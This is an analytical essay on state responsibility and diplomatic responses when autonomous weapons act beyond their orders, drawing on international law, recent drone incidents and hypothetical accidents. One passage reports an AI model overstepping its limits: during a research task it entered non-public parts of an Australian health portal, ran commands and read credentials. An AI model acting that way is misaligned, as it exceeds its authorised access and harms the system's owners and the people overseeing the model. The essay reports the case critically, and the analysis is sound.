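# How states answer for autonomous weapons that act beyond their orders

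## What it means for a weapon to act beyond its orders

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the Ukrainian officials and drone specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that no person had picked the exact object it was to strike. Onboard software chose the target near the end of the flight, most likely the station's propane tanks. The Insider reported that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building.

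Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and nobody doubted that Russia had meant to attack. But if a similar weapon struck a country at peace with its owner, the government that fielded it would have to decide whether to accept or deny responsibility for the strike, and the injured government would have to decide what to believe and whether to retaliate. States have long faced these decisions when soldiers exceeded their orders. An unauthorised act is one by a state's soldiers or weapons that the responsible government or commander did not order or permit.

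### Autonomous, remotely piloted and pre-programmed weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, and the US Defense Department use almost identical wording, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ICRC explained in a 2021 statement, reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that the weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and attacks when its sensors find something that fits. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

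A person steers a remotely piloted drone by radio or fibre-optic cable and picks its target. A drone on a pre-set route has no pilot in flight, but it flies to coordinates that someone entered beforehand, whatever is there. Neither drone selects its own target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that software that only navigates does not make a weapon autonomous either. What soldiers in Ukraine call last-mile autonomy is harder to classify. An operator designates a target, and software keeps tracking it for the final seconds, even after jamming cuts the radio link. A last-mile drone and a self-targeting one can share an airframe, a camera and a computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person or that software chose the target.

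A weapon can meet the definition of autonomous without artificial intelligence. The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, meets it by circling an area for up to nine hours and diving on any air-defence radar it detects. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the line between automated and autonomous has moved over the decades, and some specialists still call the Harpy simply a loitering munition.

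Weapons also differ in how quickly a person can stop them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack. A supervised weapon proceeds unless its operator intervenes, and a fully autonomous one gives its operator no way to intervene in time. The damage a failing weapon can do depends on its task, its surroundings and how long it takes someone to correct it. Scharre warns that, at the extreme, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

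### Four ways to depart from what the commander intended

A weapon gets software, a target profile and an area to search, which capture only part of the commander's intention, and unlike a soldier it cannot ask what an order means. Scharre therefore defines failure as behaviour that no longer accords with the operator's intention, so a weapon can fail even when it follows its program exactly.

The simplest case is a malfunction. A component breaks, or a software fault sends the weapon off course or makes it fire when it shouldn't. The human equivalent is an accident, such as a rifle going off while its owner cleans it. Nobody chose the result, and every other government has had accidents too.

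A weapon that is working properly may also mistake its target. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn gave The Verge the example of a targeting system that classifies a child in the street as a soldier, and cited research in which changing a single pixel was enough to mislead a machine-vision system. Soldiers also misidentify people, through fear, tiredness or bad light, but Scharre points out that an automated system pushed outside the conditions it was built for can make mistakes that a person would not. Such mistakes are hard for a foreign government to recognise as errors. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that in a tense period an adversary may well read them as deliberate aggression.

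Adversaries can cause a weapon to act beyond its orders by hacking it, or by using electronic warfare to jam or falsify the radio and satellite signals it relies on. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* also mentions camouflage and deception as ways to distort the data that reach an AI system. Forged orders and false uniforms can mislead soldiers in the same way. Autonomy is partly a defence against such interference, because a weapon that operates without a control link has no link to jam. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna for contact with an operator and navigated by comparing the ground with stored terrain images. Without a control link, however, the owner cannot call the weapon back.

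The last kind is an unforeseen reaction to another automated system. Suppose that one state's patrol drone turns towards any aircraft it detects to see it better, and that a neighbour's air-defence system treats any aircraft turning towards it as an attacker. Each works as designed, but together they produce an exchange of fire that neither government wanted. Such reactions are hard to rule out in advance because, as Scharre observes, a complex system has too many possible interactions, internally and with its environment, for anyone to test them all. The closest human parallel is two nervous patrols meeting in the dark, though either patrol might hesitate or call out.

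None of the four is truly equivalent to disobedience. An officer who attacks against orders has understood the order and rejected it, and has a purpose that competes with the commander's. A machine-learning system can look disobedient from outside because it derives its own rules from patterns in data, and no one can fully predict what it will do. The commander's problem in that case is not knowing how the weapon will behave.

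### Where the comparison with soldiers fails

After a soldier's unauthorised attack, both governments ask what he wanted and who in the capital wanted it too. A machine has no motive, so they look instead at the people who designed, tested and launched it. This removes one source of suspicion, since no faction of officers is trying to drag the country into war. But a government that ordered an attack can easily blame the software. Kallenborn noted that a drone attacking autonomously looks exactly like the same drone under manual control, so the injured state may have no way to check the claim.

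A government also cannot punish a machine. Court-martialing a soldier requires some sacrifice from a government, which helps persuade foreigners that it did not want the attack. Grounding a fleet of weapons or dismissing a commander may serve the same purpose, but the commander may have done nothing wrong. Writers on the subject use the term "accountability gap" for the claim that harm by an autonomous weapon may leave no individual who can fairly be held to account. Whether the state must answer for the harm is a separate question under the law of attribution, which determines when conduct is treated as the act of a state.

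Investigators can sometimes recover evidence from a weapon's data and code. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, so Ukrainian specialists could examine its terrain images and the code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. A captured soldier might have told them less, or lied. The investigators were lucky, because encryption or a more complete explosion would have left them with little to examine. Even when investigators can recover a list of target types, it does not explain why a weapon chose a particular object on a particular day.

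The largest difference from an insubordinate colonel, who reveals little about the next colonel, is that a fault in one weapon's software is probably present in every weapon that runs it. Scharre raises the possibility of large numbers failing at once. A foreign government that accepts an apology for the first strike therefore still has reason to ask what has been done about the rest of the fleet. The fault may also be easier to fix than a mutinous officer corps, since one correction can go to every copy. Both points would be weaker for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because their behaviour could drift from the version that engineers tested, though most AI systems today learn only from fixed training data.

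### What the two governments can do

Before either government can respond sensibly, someone has to establish whose weapon it was and why it acted. This factual step, identification, is separate from the legal question of attribution. The state that fielded the weapon may know the answers much sooner than the injured state, which gives it an advantage in choosing its reply.

| Response of the fielding state | What its government does |
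|---|---|
| Silence | Makes no statement about the act |
| Denial | Disputes that the act took place or that its forces or weapons did it |
| Disavowal | States that it did not order or approve an act done by its own forces, agents or machines |
| Apology | Expresses regret to the injured state, with or without admitting a breach of law |
| Payment | Compensates the victims, either as a legal duty or *ex gratia*, which means without admitting one |
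| Reversal | Undoes the effects, for example by withdrawing forces or returning territory |
| Adoption | Accepts after the event an act that it had not ordered |

A government can disavow an act, apologise for it and pay compensation in the same week, but it cannot easily disavow the act while keeping the gains. Autonomous weapons narrow the choice in one respect, because a strike that killed people cannot be undone, while troops who seized a town can withdraw. The closest a government can come to reversing such a strike is to take the remaining weapons out of service.

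The injured state can accept the explanation, protest and demand an inquiry, take countermeasures, or use force. Countermeasures are non-forcible breaches of duties the injured state owes to the wrongdoing state, which the law permits in order to make that state stop and repair the wrong. Governments have responded quite differently to incidents with uncrewed aircraft, as The Forge recounts. In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences in return. When Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and used cyber-attacks on Iranian radar sites and missile batteries instead. People controlled the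 drones in both incidents, so neither shows how a government would respond to a claim that a machine had acted by itself.

### The direct record

There is no publicly confirmed case of an autonomous weapon starting a crisis between states. In 2026 South Korea expressed regret and Ukraine apologised over drones that had crossed borders, but none of those drones has been publicly confirmed to have selected its own target. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred because, as Anews observed, public information often does not show how far people were involved in a given attack.

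The best-known candidate for a first autonomous attack on people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on an offensive a year earlier by the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and can fly under manual control or steer by machine vision. The panel said the weapon was programmed so that it could attack without a data connection to an operator.

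The headlines claimed more than that passage supports. It groups the Kargu-2 with other drones and describes what the weapon could do without stating that it attacked autonomously. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use; McDonald replied that the Kargu-2 can operate that way "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it hard to trace any death to one weapon. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the weapon had caused any casualties. The panel did write of "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean Haftar's men, but the phrase follows a mention of their Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and most naturally refers to those. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly refers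 to a "possible use".

Turkish officials and the manufacturer rejected the story. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish official Demir as insisting that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. According to The EurAsian Times, the head of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack. Both had an interest in saying so, and STM's publicity had promoted the drone's use of machine learning against vehicles and people. Even if the strongest reading of the panel's report is right, the forces that launched the weapon wanted it to attack Haftar's retreating troops, and no one has shown that it went beyond what they intended.

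The same holds for a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. The account comes from a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that ten quadcopters flew to the front with their autonomous mode on. According to Tom's Hardware, piloted drones sent afterwards to inspect the area found what the observers took to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck". As a drone maker, Kokhanovskyy is not a disinterested witness. The use he described was also deliberate.

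A near-crisis in the spring of 2026 began with a machine's mistake, though no autonomous weapon was involved. American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it carried components for nuclear weapons, according to CNN's account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to interpret the intelligence, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. If the account is accurate, people caught the error because the operation needed people to carry it out. If an autonomous weapon had acted on the same mistake, there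 might have been no time to catch it.

Evidence of how governments behave after an unordered attack must therefore come from older and less automated incidents, such as Japanese officers acting without their government's approval in Manchuria in 1931, or India accidentally firing a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Such cases can show how leaders decided under uncertainty and what made a disavowal believable, because those problems arise whether a person or a machine fired. They cannot show how often autonomous weapons will fail, or whether a foreign government will believe that one did. The cases were also chosen to differ sharply. Some governments kept what an unauthorised attack had won, while others paid for the damage. Because the cases are not a representative sample, and governments have good reason to settle smaller incidents quietly, they cannot show how often an unordered attack leads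 to war.

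## When an unordered act is legally the state's own

Under international law, an attack can be a state's own act even if its government disavows it, because attribution seldom depends on what the government intended. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law. Its 59 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments generally accept them as a record of customary law, which binds every state.

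Under Article 2, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A government that loses the argument over attribution can therefore still avoid responsibility if the attack breached none of those obligations.

### Soldiers who exceed their orders

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Armed forces are state organs, so when a unit opens fire, the state has acted, whether or not the defence minister knew.

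Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions, as long as it was acting in its official capacity. The Commission's commentary, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook on the law of war, includes an older formula covering unauthorised acts that officials perform "under cover of their official character". Two claims against Mexico from the 1920s show how far the rule extends.

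The Youmans claim arose from a riot in the town of Angangueo in 1880, when a mob besieged three Americans in a house after a quarrel over wages. The mayor sent soldiers to disperse the mob, but the soldiers fired on the house, and all three Americans died. Mexico argued that it was not responsible for soldiers who had violated their orders. A joint US-Mexican commission rejected this argument in 1926. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or kill civilians always disobey some rule, so under Mexico's argument states would never be responsible for such acts.

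In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico City. When he failed to pay, they took him to a barracks and shot him. Although this was not a military operation, the French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. The commission would have excused the state only if they had acted as private individuals, with no connection to their official function.

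Extortion and murder do not break the link between an officer and his state, so a malfunction on an authorised mission could hardly do so. The two claims apply to autonomous weapons only indirectly, however, because both concern people who knew what they were supposed to do. A drone is not an organ of the state and cannot disobey, so the state answers for the conduct of the soldiers who launched it. A weapon also has no private purposes, so the exception for private conduct would matter only if a soldier took one for his own use. Even that exception may not apply in wartime. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces, and some commentators read this as including what they do in a private capacity.

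### Private conduct and later adoption

Private persons do not normally act for the state. Article 8 makes the main exception for people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts disagree about how much control this takes. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan contras, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", meaning a general role in organising, coordinating or planning a group's military actions.

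The International Court of Justice expressly declined to adopt the looser test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, still prefers that test for armed groups that use AI-enabled weapons, because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a foreign patron directed a given attack. Under the stricter test, a militia's attacks would probably not be attributed to a government that only supplied it with autonomous drones. A government that chose the target profile and search area for a particular attack would come much closer to directing it. A government that supplies another state can also be responsible under Article 16 if it knowingly assists that state's wrongful acts.

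An incident in Australia shows how much attribution to a state depends on who operates the system. In June 2026 OpenAI, an American company, was testing an unreleased model internally. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' data.

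OpenAI learnt of the 18 June intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the federal government was considering whether the Medicare breach violated Australian law.

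If a US military unit had run the same software and it had strayed into the same portal, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States under Articles 4 and 7, with or without orders. OpenAI is not a state organ, so the intrusion was a private act unless the US government instructed or controlled the test, and Australia has pursued the company over it. The United States could still be responsible for its own omission, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. But that duty requires only diligence, and it is hard to breach over an intrusion the company itself had not noticed. The case involved no weapon or physical damage, and it bears on autonomous weapons mainly where a manufacturer is testing one. If a prototype crossed a border during a purely commercial trial, that would likewise be a private act, but it might be the state's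 act if the military directed the trial.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The leading example is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice held that the initial seizure by militants was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the authorities had decided to prolong it. Merely welcoming an attack is not enough. Article 11 adds nothing when a state's own forces carry out an attack, because the act is already the state's. But a government that has embraced such an attack can hardly plead afterwards that it was a mistake.

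### Whether a machine's choice is an act of the state

The Commission wrote these rules about people, so lawyers have had to ask how they apply when no person chose the target. They disagree more about the reasoning than about the answer.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, makes the simplest argument for attributing an unordered act to the state. An autonomous weapon, however unpredictable, remains a tool of the people who use it. When soldiers launch one, the resulting attack is theirs and therefore the state's, even if it strikes targets the operator did not intend, which the US Defense Department calls "unintended engagements".

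Bérénice Boutin, another international lawyer, also regards today's weapons as instruments, but she thinks the link to a person needs closer examination. In her view, only human conduct can engage a state's responsibility, and that conduct must have helped to cause the breach. The operator's contribution shrinks as machines take over more of the work. An operator with seconds to override an air-defence system in automatic mode has little real influence, and one who approves a computer's recommendations may have no real means of checking them. Boutin therefore looks to the commanders and officials who decided to field the system and set its limits. The link to any human might be too weak only if a machine were far more independent than present ones. For that case, she considers treating the machine itself as an agent under state direction, within Article 8, though she finds this troubling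 because it supports the idea that machines are persons.

Gaeta objects to the requirement of causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. The state acts when people perform its functions, whether they or their software produced the harmful result. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if deciding to deploy a nearly autonomous system is a sufficient link, deciding to deploy a fully autonomous one should be too. Her most practical objection is that she reads Article 7 as not covering agents who fall only under Article 8. If a machine were in that category, the state could be answerable for the acts it ordered, while its responsibility for unordered acts would remain in doubt.

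Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that present law attributes such attacks to the state through the commander who authorised the weapon's use, but she worries that this could be unfair to the commander. As long as the state's responsibility depends on his wrongful conduct, he may face disciplinary or criminal charges for something he could not have foreseen, such as when a complex weapon passes its legal review, is used in conditions like those of its tests and still malfunctions. For future law, she suggests reading "organs" in Article 4 as "organs or agents" and counting the most autonomous weapons as agents, so that the state would answer for them directly. This would cover only systems able to change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework, and she said no such systems existed. Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*,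 uses "fully autonomous" more loosely, for the drones that Ukraine reportedly tested against Russian soldiers in 2024. Those drones need only have chosen targets without an operator to fit the description.

Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled until lawyers decide what an AI system is, according to Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Lee argues that if machines one day escape human control so completely that they warrant legal personality of their own, it would be problematic to blame an owner who neither knew of their actions nor controlled them. Gupta replies that existing law suffices for existing systems, and that a state could in any case be responsible for failing to prevent harm by a rogue machine. He also claims that Boutin absolves the state in her hardest case, but she concluded that no responsibility gap exists for states.

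Gaeta's view is the most persuasive for any weapon a military now fields, and it has the practical advantage of denying governments an easy excuse. If unpredictability broke the link to the state, armed forces would gain legally from using weapons they understood poorly. Governments have not claimed such an exemption. A UN group of governmental experts stated in 2022 that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, including acts involving autonomous weapons. That statement assumes the state has committed a wrongful act, so it does not settle how attribution works, but it gives no support to a state that blames its software.

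### The accountability gap for individuals

State responsibility can lead to compensation, but it does not send anyone to prison. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sets out the best-known argument that autonomous weapons would leave no one to punish. A robot cannot form a criminal intention or suffer punishment. A commander would be guilty if they deliberately used one to kill civilians, but probably not if it killed civilians unexpectedly. Command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes they should have prevented or punished, requires a subordinate capable of committing a crime. Civil suits against programmers and manufacturers would face legal immunities, high costs and the difficulty of proving a defect.

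The argument concerns individuals. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* describes the gap more broadly, as a failure of legal frameworks to attribute responsibility for what such systems do. But Human Rights Watch itself thought the state using the weapon could be held responsible fairly easily.

The main obstacle to conviction is the mental element of the crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the Court has read this as excluding recklessness, which means foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk. On this reading, a commander who knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes farm vehicles for armoured ones and launches it near a village anyway may not have committed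 the war crime of attacking civilians.

Gaeta answers part of the argument by noting that a person always performs the criminal act, which is launching the attack, so the gap can concern only what that person knew and wanted. Even when a strike is unexpected, that person may well have the necessary intent if they reused a weapon that had already hit the wrong targets. The case for a gap is therefore strongest for the first failure of a well-tested weapon and weakens with each repetition. Programmers are harder to prosecute, because war crimes must be connected with an armed conflict and programmers usually work in peacetime. Marta Bo has argued that they could still be guilty if they could foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta suggests exploring whether the duty to review new weapons, which Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol places on states, could also bind the individuals who carry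 out the reviews.

Other writers question whether machines create the gap at all. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will aim far more accurately than people. Bo also disputes that mistakes in war must always leave an accountability gap, whether or not AI causes them. Pacholska agrees that a gap exists but attributes it to the law of war's tolerance of honest mistakes, which long predates AI. Some writers would close the gap through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject that solution in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. Their caution is reasonable where the penalty is prison, but strict liability for states raises a different issue because the usual consequence is payment.

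### Attribution without a breach

Pacholska gives an example in which villagers' deaths are the state's act whether or not anyone checks the target, but the check affects whether the state has broken the law. An army base has an automated defence system that looks for armed people approaching with apparent hostile intent. One night, villagers fleeing an attack come towards the base across the fields, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. Pacholska finds no breach if the commander asks his sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and he then orders the system to fire, provided that no further precaution was feasible. If the system fires without any such check, the state has broken the law by failing to do what it could to verify the target.

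Which outcome follows depends on the standard of care, meaning how careful a state must have been for its mistake not to count as a breach. Under strict liability, the mistake is a breach however careful the state was. An alternative rule excuses an honest and reasonable mistake, one where the decision-maker sincerely believed the facts he acted on and a sensible person with only the information he had at the time could have believed them too.

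Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians during a war is lawful if the attacker made a reasonable mistake. In support of tolerating such mistakes, Pacholska cites the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct rather than for damage alone. Gaeta thinks that many of the prohibitions, including the one on attacking civilians, apply whatever the attacker believed. Some scholars infer from *ex gratia* payments to victims that reasonable mistakes are lawful, but Pacholska calls this inference feeble because states pay on the same basis after obvious violations.

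The UN Charter governs a strike that starts a conflict. It bans the use of force but makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words protect only a state that was actually under attack. In 1988, however, the United States suggested that a mistaken act of self-defence might not be unlawful, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted this excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes made when there was no time to deliberate.

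Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, suggests that when a machine makes the decision, reasonableness depends on what the state did beforehand, since the machine has no beliefs to examine. The state would have to train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions, and review whether it could be used lawfully. Because such systems are new and dangerous, Deeks would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing automated system. If governments think these extra checks go beyond what a reasonable state would do, she proposes that they adopt a stricter standard that includes them, which she calls "abundance of caution". She describes her conclusions as preliminary because scholars have written little on the question and states have left few precedents.

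Strict liability would be easier for the injured state to use, because nobody would have to examine the other side's secret test records. Governments have accepted it in at least one field, but not for weapons. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it does on the ground. A standard of reasonableness gives the weapon's owner a legal incentive to test carefully, but the owner holds most of the evidence needed to apply it. Deeks addresses this by placing the burden of proof on the state whose system made the mistake.

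### Three accidents under the sea

Deeks tests these standards on three hypothetical accidents involving armed underwater drones that their owners have trained to act in self-defence without waiting for orders.

In her first scenario, State A's drones patrol at sea indefinitely and fire missiles when they detect an attack. They have passed the military's standard tests. Two warships from State B pass peacefully through A's territorial waters, as international law allows. The drones malfunction, classify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. Flawed training data, poor tests or an overly sensitive threat-detection setting might be to blame, but the engineers may never find out the cause.

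Under strict liability, A has clearly used force unlawfully. Under the reasonableness standard, A may not have committed a breach if it can show that its precautions were sound and that the error was equivalent to an honest and reasonable human mistake. It might still have to pay for the ships, and Deeks thinks a reasonable state would deactivate the drones and retest them. Under "abundance of caution", A would probably lose, because in her view thorough testing should have prevented the error. That reasoning is questionable, because no one can test every situation a complex weapon may encounter. If an accident is enough to prove that testing was inadequate, "abundance of caution" is in effect the same as strict liability.

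In the next accident, State B sabotages A's drone training data, knowing that the drones may then fire on harmless objects. They mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. If B corrupted the data before A's weapons review, A is probably responsible, assuming that reasonable security would have kept B out and reasonable tests would have exposed the damage. If B hacked the finished weapons after sound testing, A can argue that it took proper care, or plead *force majeure*.

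*Force majeure* is an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond a state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. Article 23 of the Commission's articles excuses the resulting breach, but the plea fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. Some lawyers would let A plead *force majeure* after a late and skilful hack. Others would answer that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons should expect attempts to hack them. The article on coercion also fits poorly, because B did not force A's government to do anything. Because B hijacked the weapons, this is the one scenario in which a lawyer might question whether the strike was A's act at all.

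B has at least interfered unlawfully in A's affairs. If B could foresee that the drones would fire missiles, there is a much stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C, and it arguably also broke the law of war by enabling an indiscriminate attack. C may know only that A's weapons have struck a ship full of passengers. Deeks thinks A would need to contact C at once and perhaps give it access to the drones' forensic records. A state that keeps poor records, or considers them too secret to share, would be unable to prove its innocence.

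The third scenario involves no malfunction or cheating. A's drones meet B's just outside A's territorial waters and move closer to examine them with active sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, as their training requires. A's drones have learnt to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. B's drones, trained to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, then sink A's drones.

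State A's programming looks careless, since jamming is not very threatening and its drones could have given other warnings before firing warning shots. The official American view is that warning shots are not a use of force, but another machine may not recognise them as warnings. State B's drones were in international waters, where a shot nearby might reasonably look like an attack, although no human life was at stake when they fired back. A plea of *force majeure* would probably fail for both governments. Deeks argues that such an encounter might have qualified as *force majeure* in 2015, when it would have been rare, but that states now deploy enough of these systems to foresee it. Each state should have tested its drones against an opponent and raised the threshold for a response.

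The law is less clear on ordinary malfunctions. Pacholska observes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical failure, as distinct from a design flaw, as *force majeure*. Gaeta doubts that a state using autonomous weapons could often meet the strict conditions for this excuse. A software fault that was present from the day the weapon entered service looks more like a design flaw than a mechanical failure, so the excuse is likely to be narrow in practice. Even when the excuse is valid, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss.

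### What a responsible state owes

If an act is attributable to a state and unlawful, the state must stop it and make full reparation. The table lists the duties in the order of the articles, with examples of what each might mean for an autonomous weapon.

| Duty | Content | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation (Article 30) | End a breach that is still going on | Recall or disable weapons that are still attacking |
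| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition (Article 30) | Offer them if circumstances so require | Ground the fleet, correct the software and explain the correction |
| Restitution (Article 35) | Restore the earlier situation, unless this is impossible or wholly disproportionate | Return a captured vessel |
| Compensation (Article 36) | Pay for financially assessable damage that restitution does not make good | Pay for ships, buildings, medical care and lost income |
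| Satisfaction (Article 37) | Acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise formally for injury that the other remedies cannot repair | Make a formal apology to the injured state |

A government may pay *ex gratia* or express regret without conceding that the law requires it. This is useful when the injured government mainly wants the matter to end, but less so when it needs to know whether the accident will happen again. Guarantees of non-repetition are likely to matter more after a software error than after one soldier's crime, because identical weapons may share the fault.

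### What the injured state may do

If the responsible state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade or aviation agreement. Article 49 allows them only to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. Under Article 50, they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Under Article 51, they must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong. The injured state must normally first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although Article 52 permits urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not take or continue countermeasures once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states. Under Article 53, it must end them when the other state complies.

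According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own peril if it is wrong about the original breach. Suppose that B suspends a treaty after A's drones sink B's ships, and a tribunal later finds that A made an honest and reasonable mistake. B would then have broken the law even though A had not. A might thus benefit from a generous standard that is not available to B. B therefore has good reason to demand the weapon's records before it takes any step that only the law of countermeasures could justify.

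Under Article 48, other states can invoke responsibility when the breached obligation is owed to the international community as a whole, which includes the fundamental rules protecting civilians. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without settling whether these include countermeasures. Zigane suggests suspending exports of autonomous weapons and their components, or restricting access to the digital infrastructure they run on, but notes that alliances and commercial interests have made governments reluctant to do so.

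The victim state may use force only in self-defence, against an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice distinguished such attacks from "a mere frontier incident", so a small stray strike might not qualify. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the Court also asked whether the earlier strikes on shipping had been aimed at the United States. That suggests an attack nobody intended may fall outside the right of self-defence, though lawyers dispute how far intention matters. Force must also be necessary and proportionate. If the strike is over and the victim believes the owner's explanation, bombing the owner's bases would serve no defensive purpose. If more of the faulty weapons are still on their way and nobody can recall them, the victim may shoot them down, even if the owner's apology is sincere.

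## Japan in 1931 and 1937: one unauthorised attack kept, another repudiated

Under the rule on acts beyond authority, Japan was responsible for what its soldiers and airmen did in China, whether or not the government had ordered it, but the rule did not determine how the government would respond. In 1931 army officers began conquering Manchuria, now north-eastern China, against the cabinet's wishes, and Japan kept the territory. In 1937 naval aircraft sank an American gunboat, and Japan apologised the next day and paid for the damage within five months.

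### The plot at Mukden

Japan had controlled the South Manchuria Railway and a leased territory on the coast since 1905. The Kwantung Army, a garrison of about 10,400 men, guarded both. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese ruler of the rest of Manchuria, had about 250,000 troops.

*Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson, 2024) describes how two of the garrison's staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, planned the conquest of Manchuria. They wanted its resources for a future war with the West and expected the Soviet Union to take the region if Japan did not. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro's cabinet preferred to settle disputes with China by negotiation. From 1929 the officers drew up operations that would trigger one another and be hard to halt once begun. They needed only a crisis to start the operations, and Ishiwara wrote in 1931 that the army could create one and "force the nation to go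 along".

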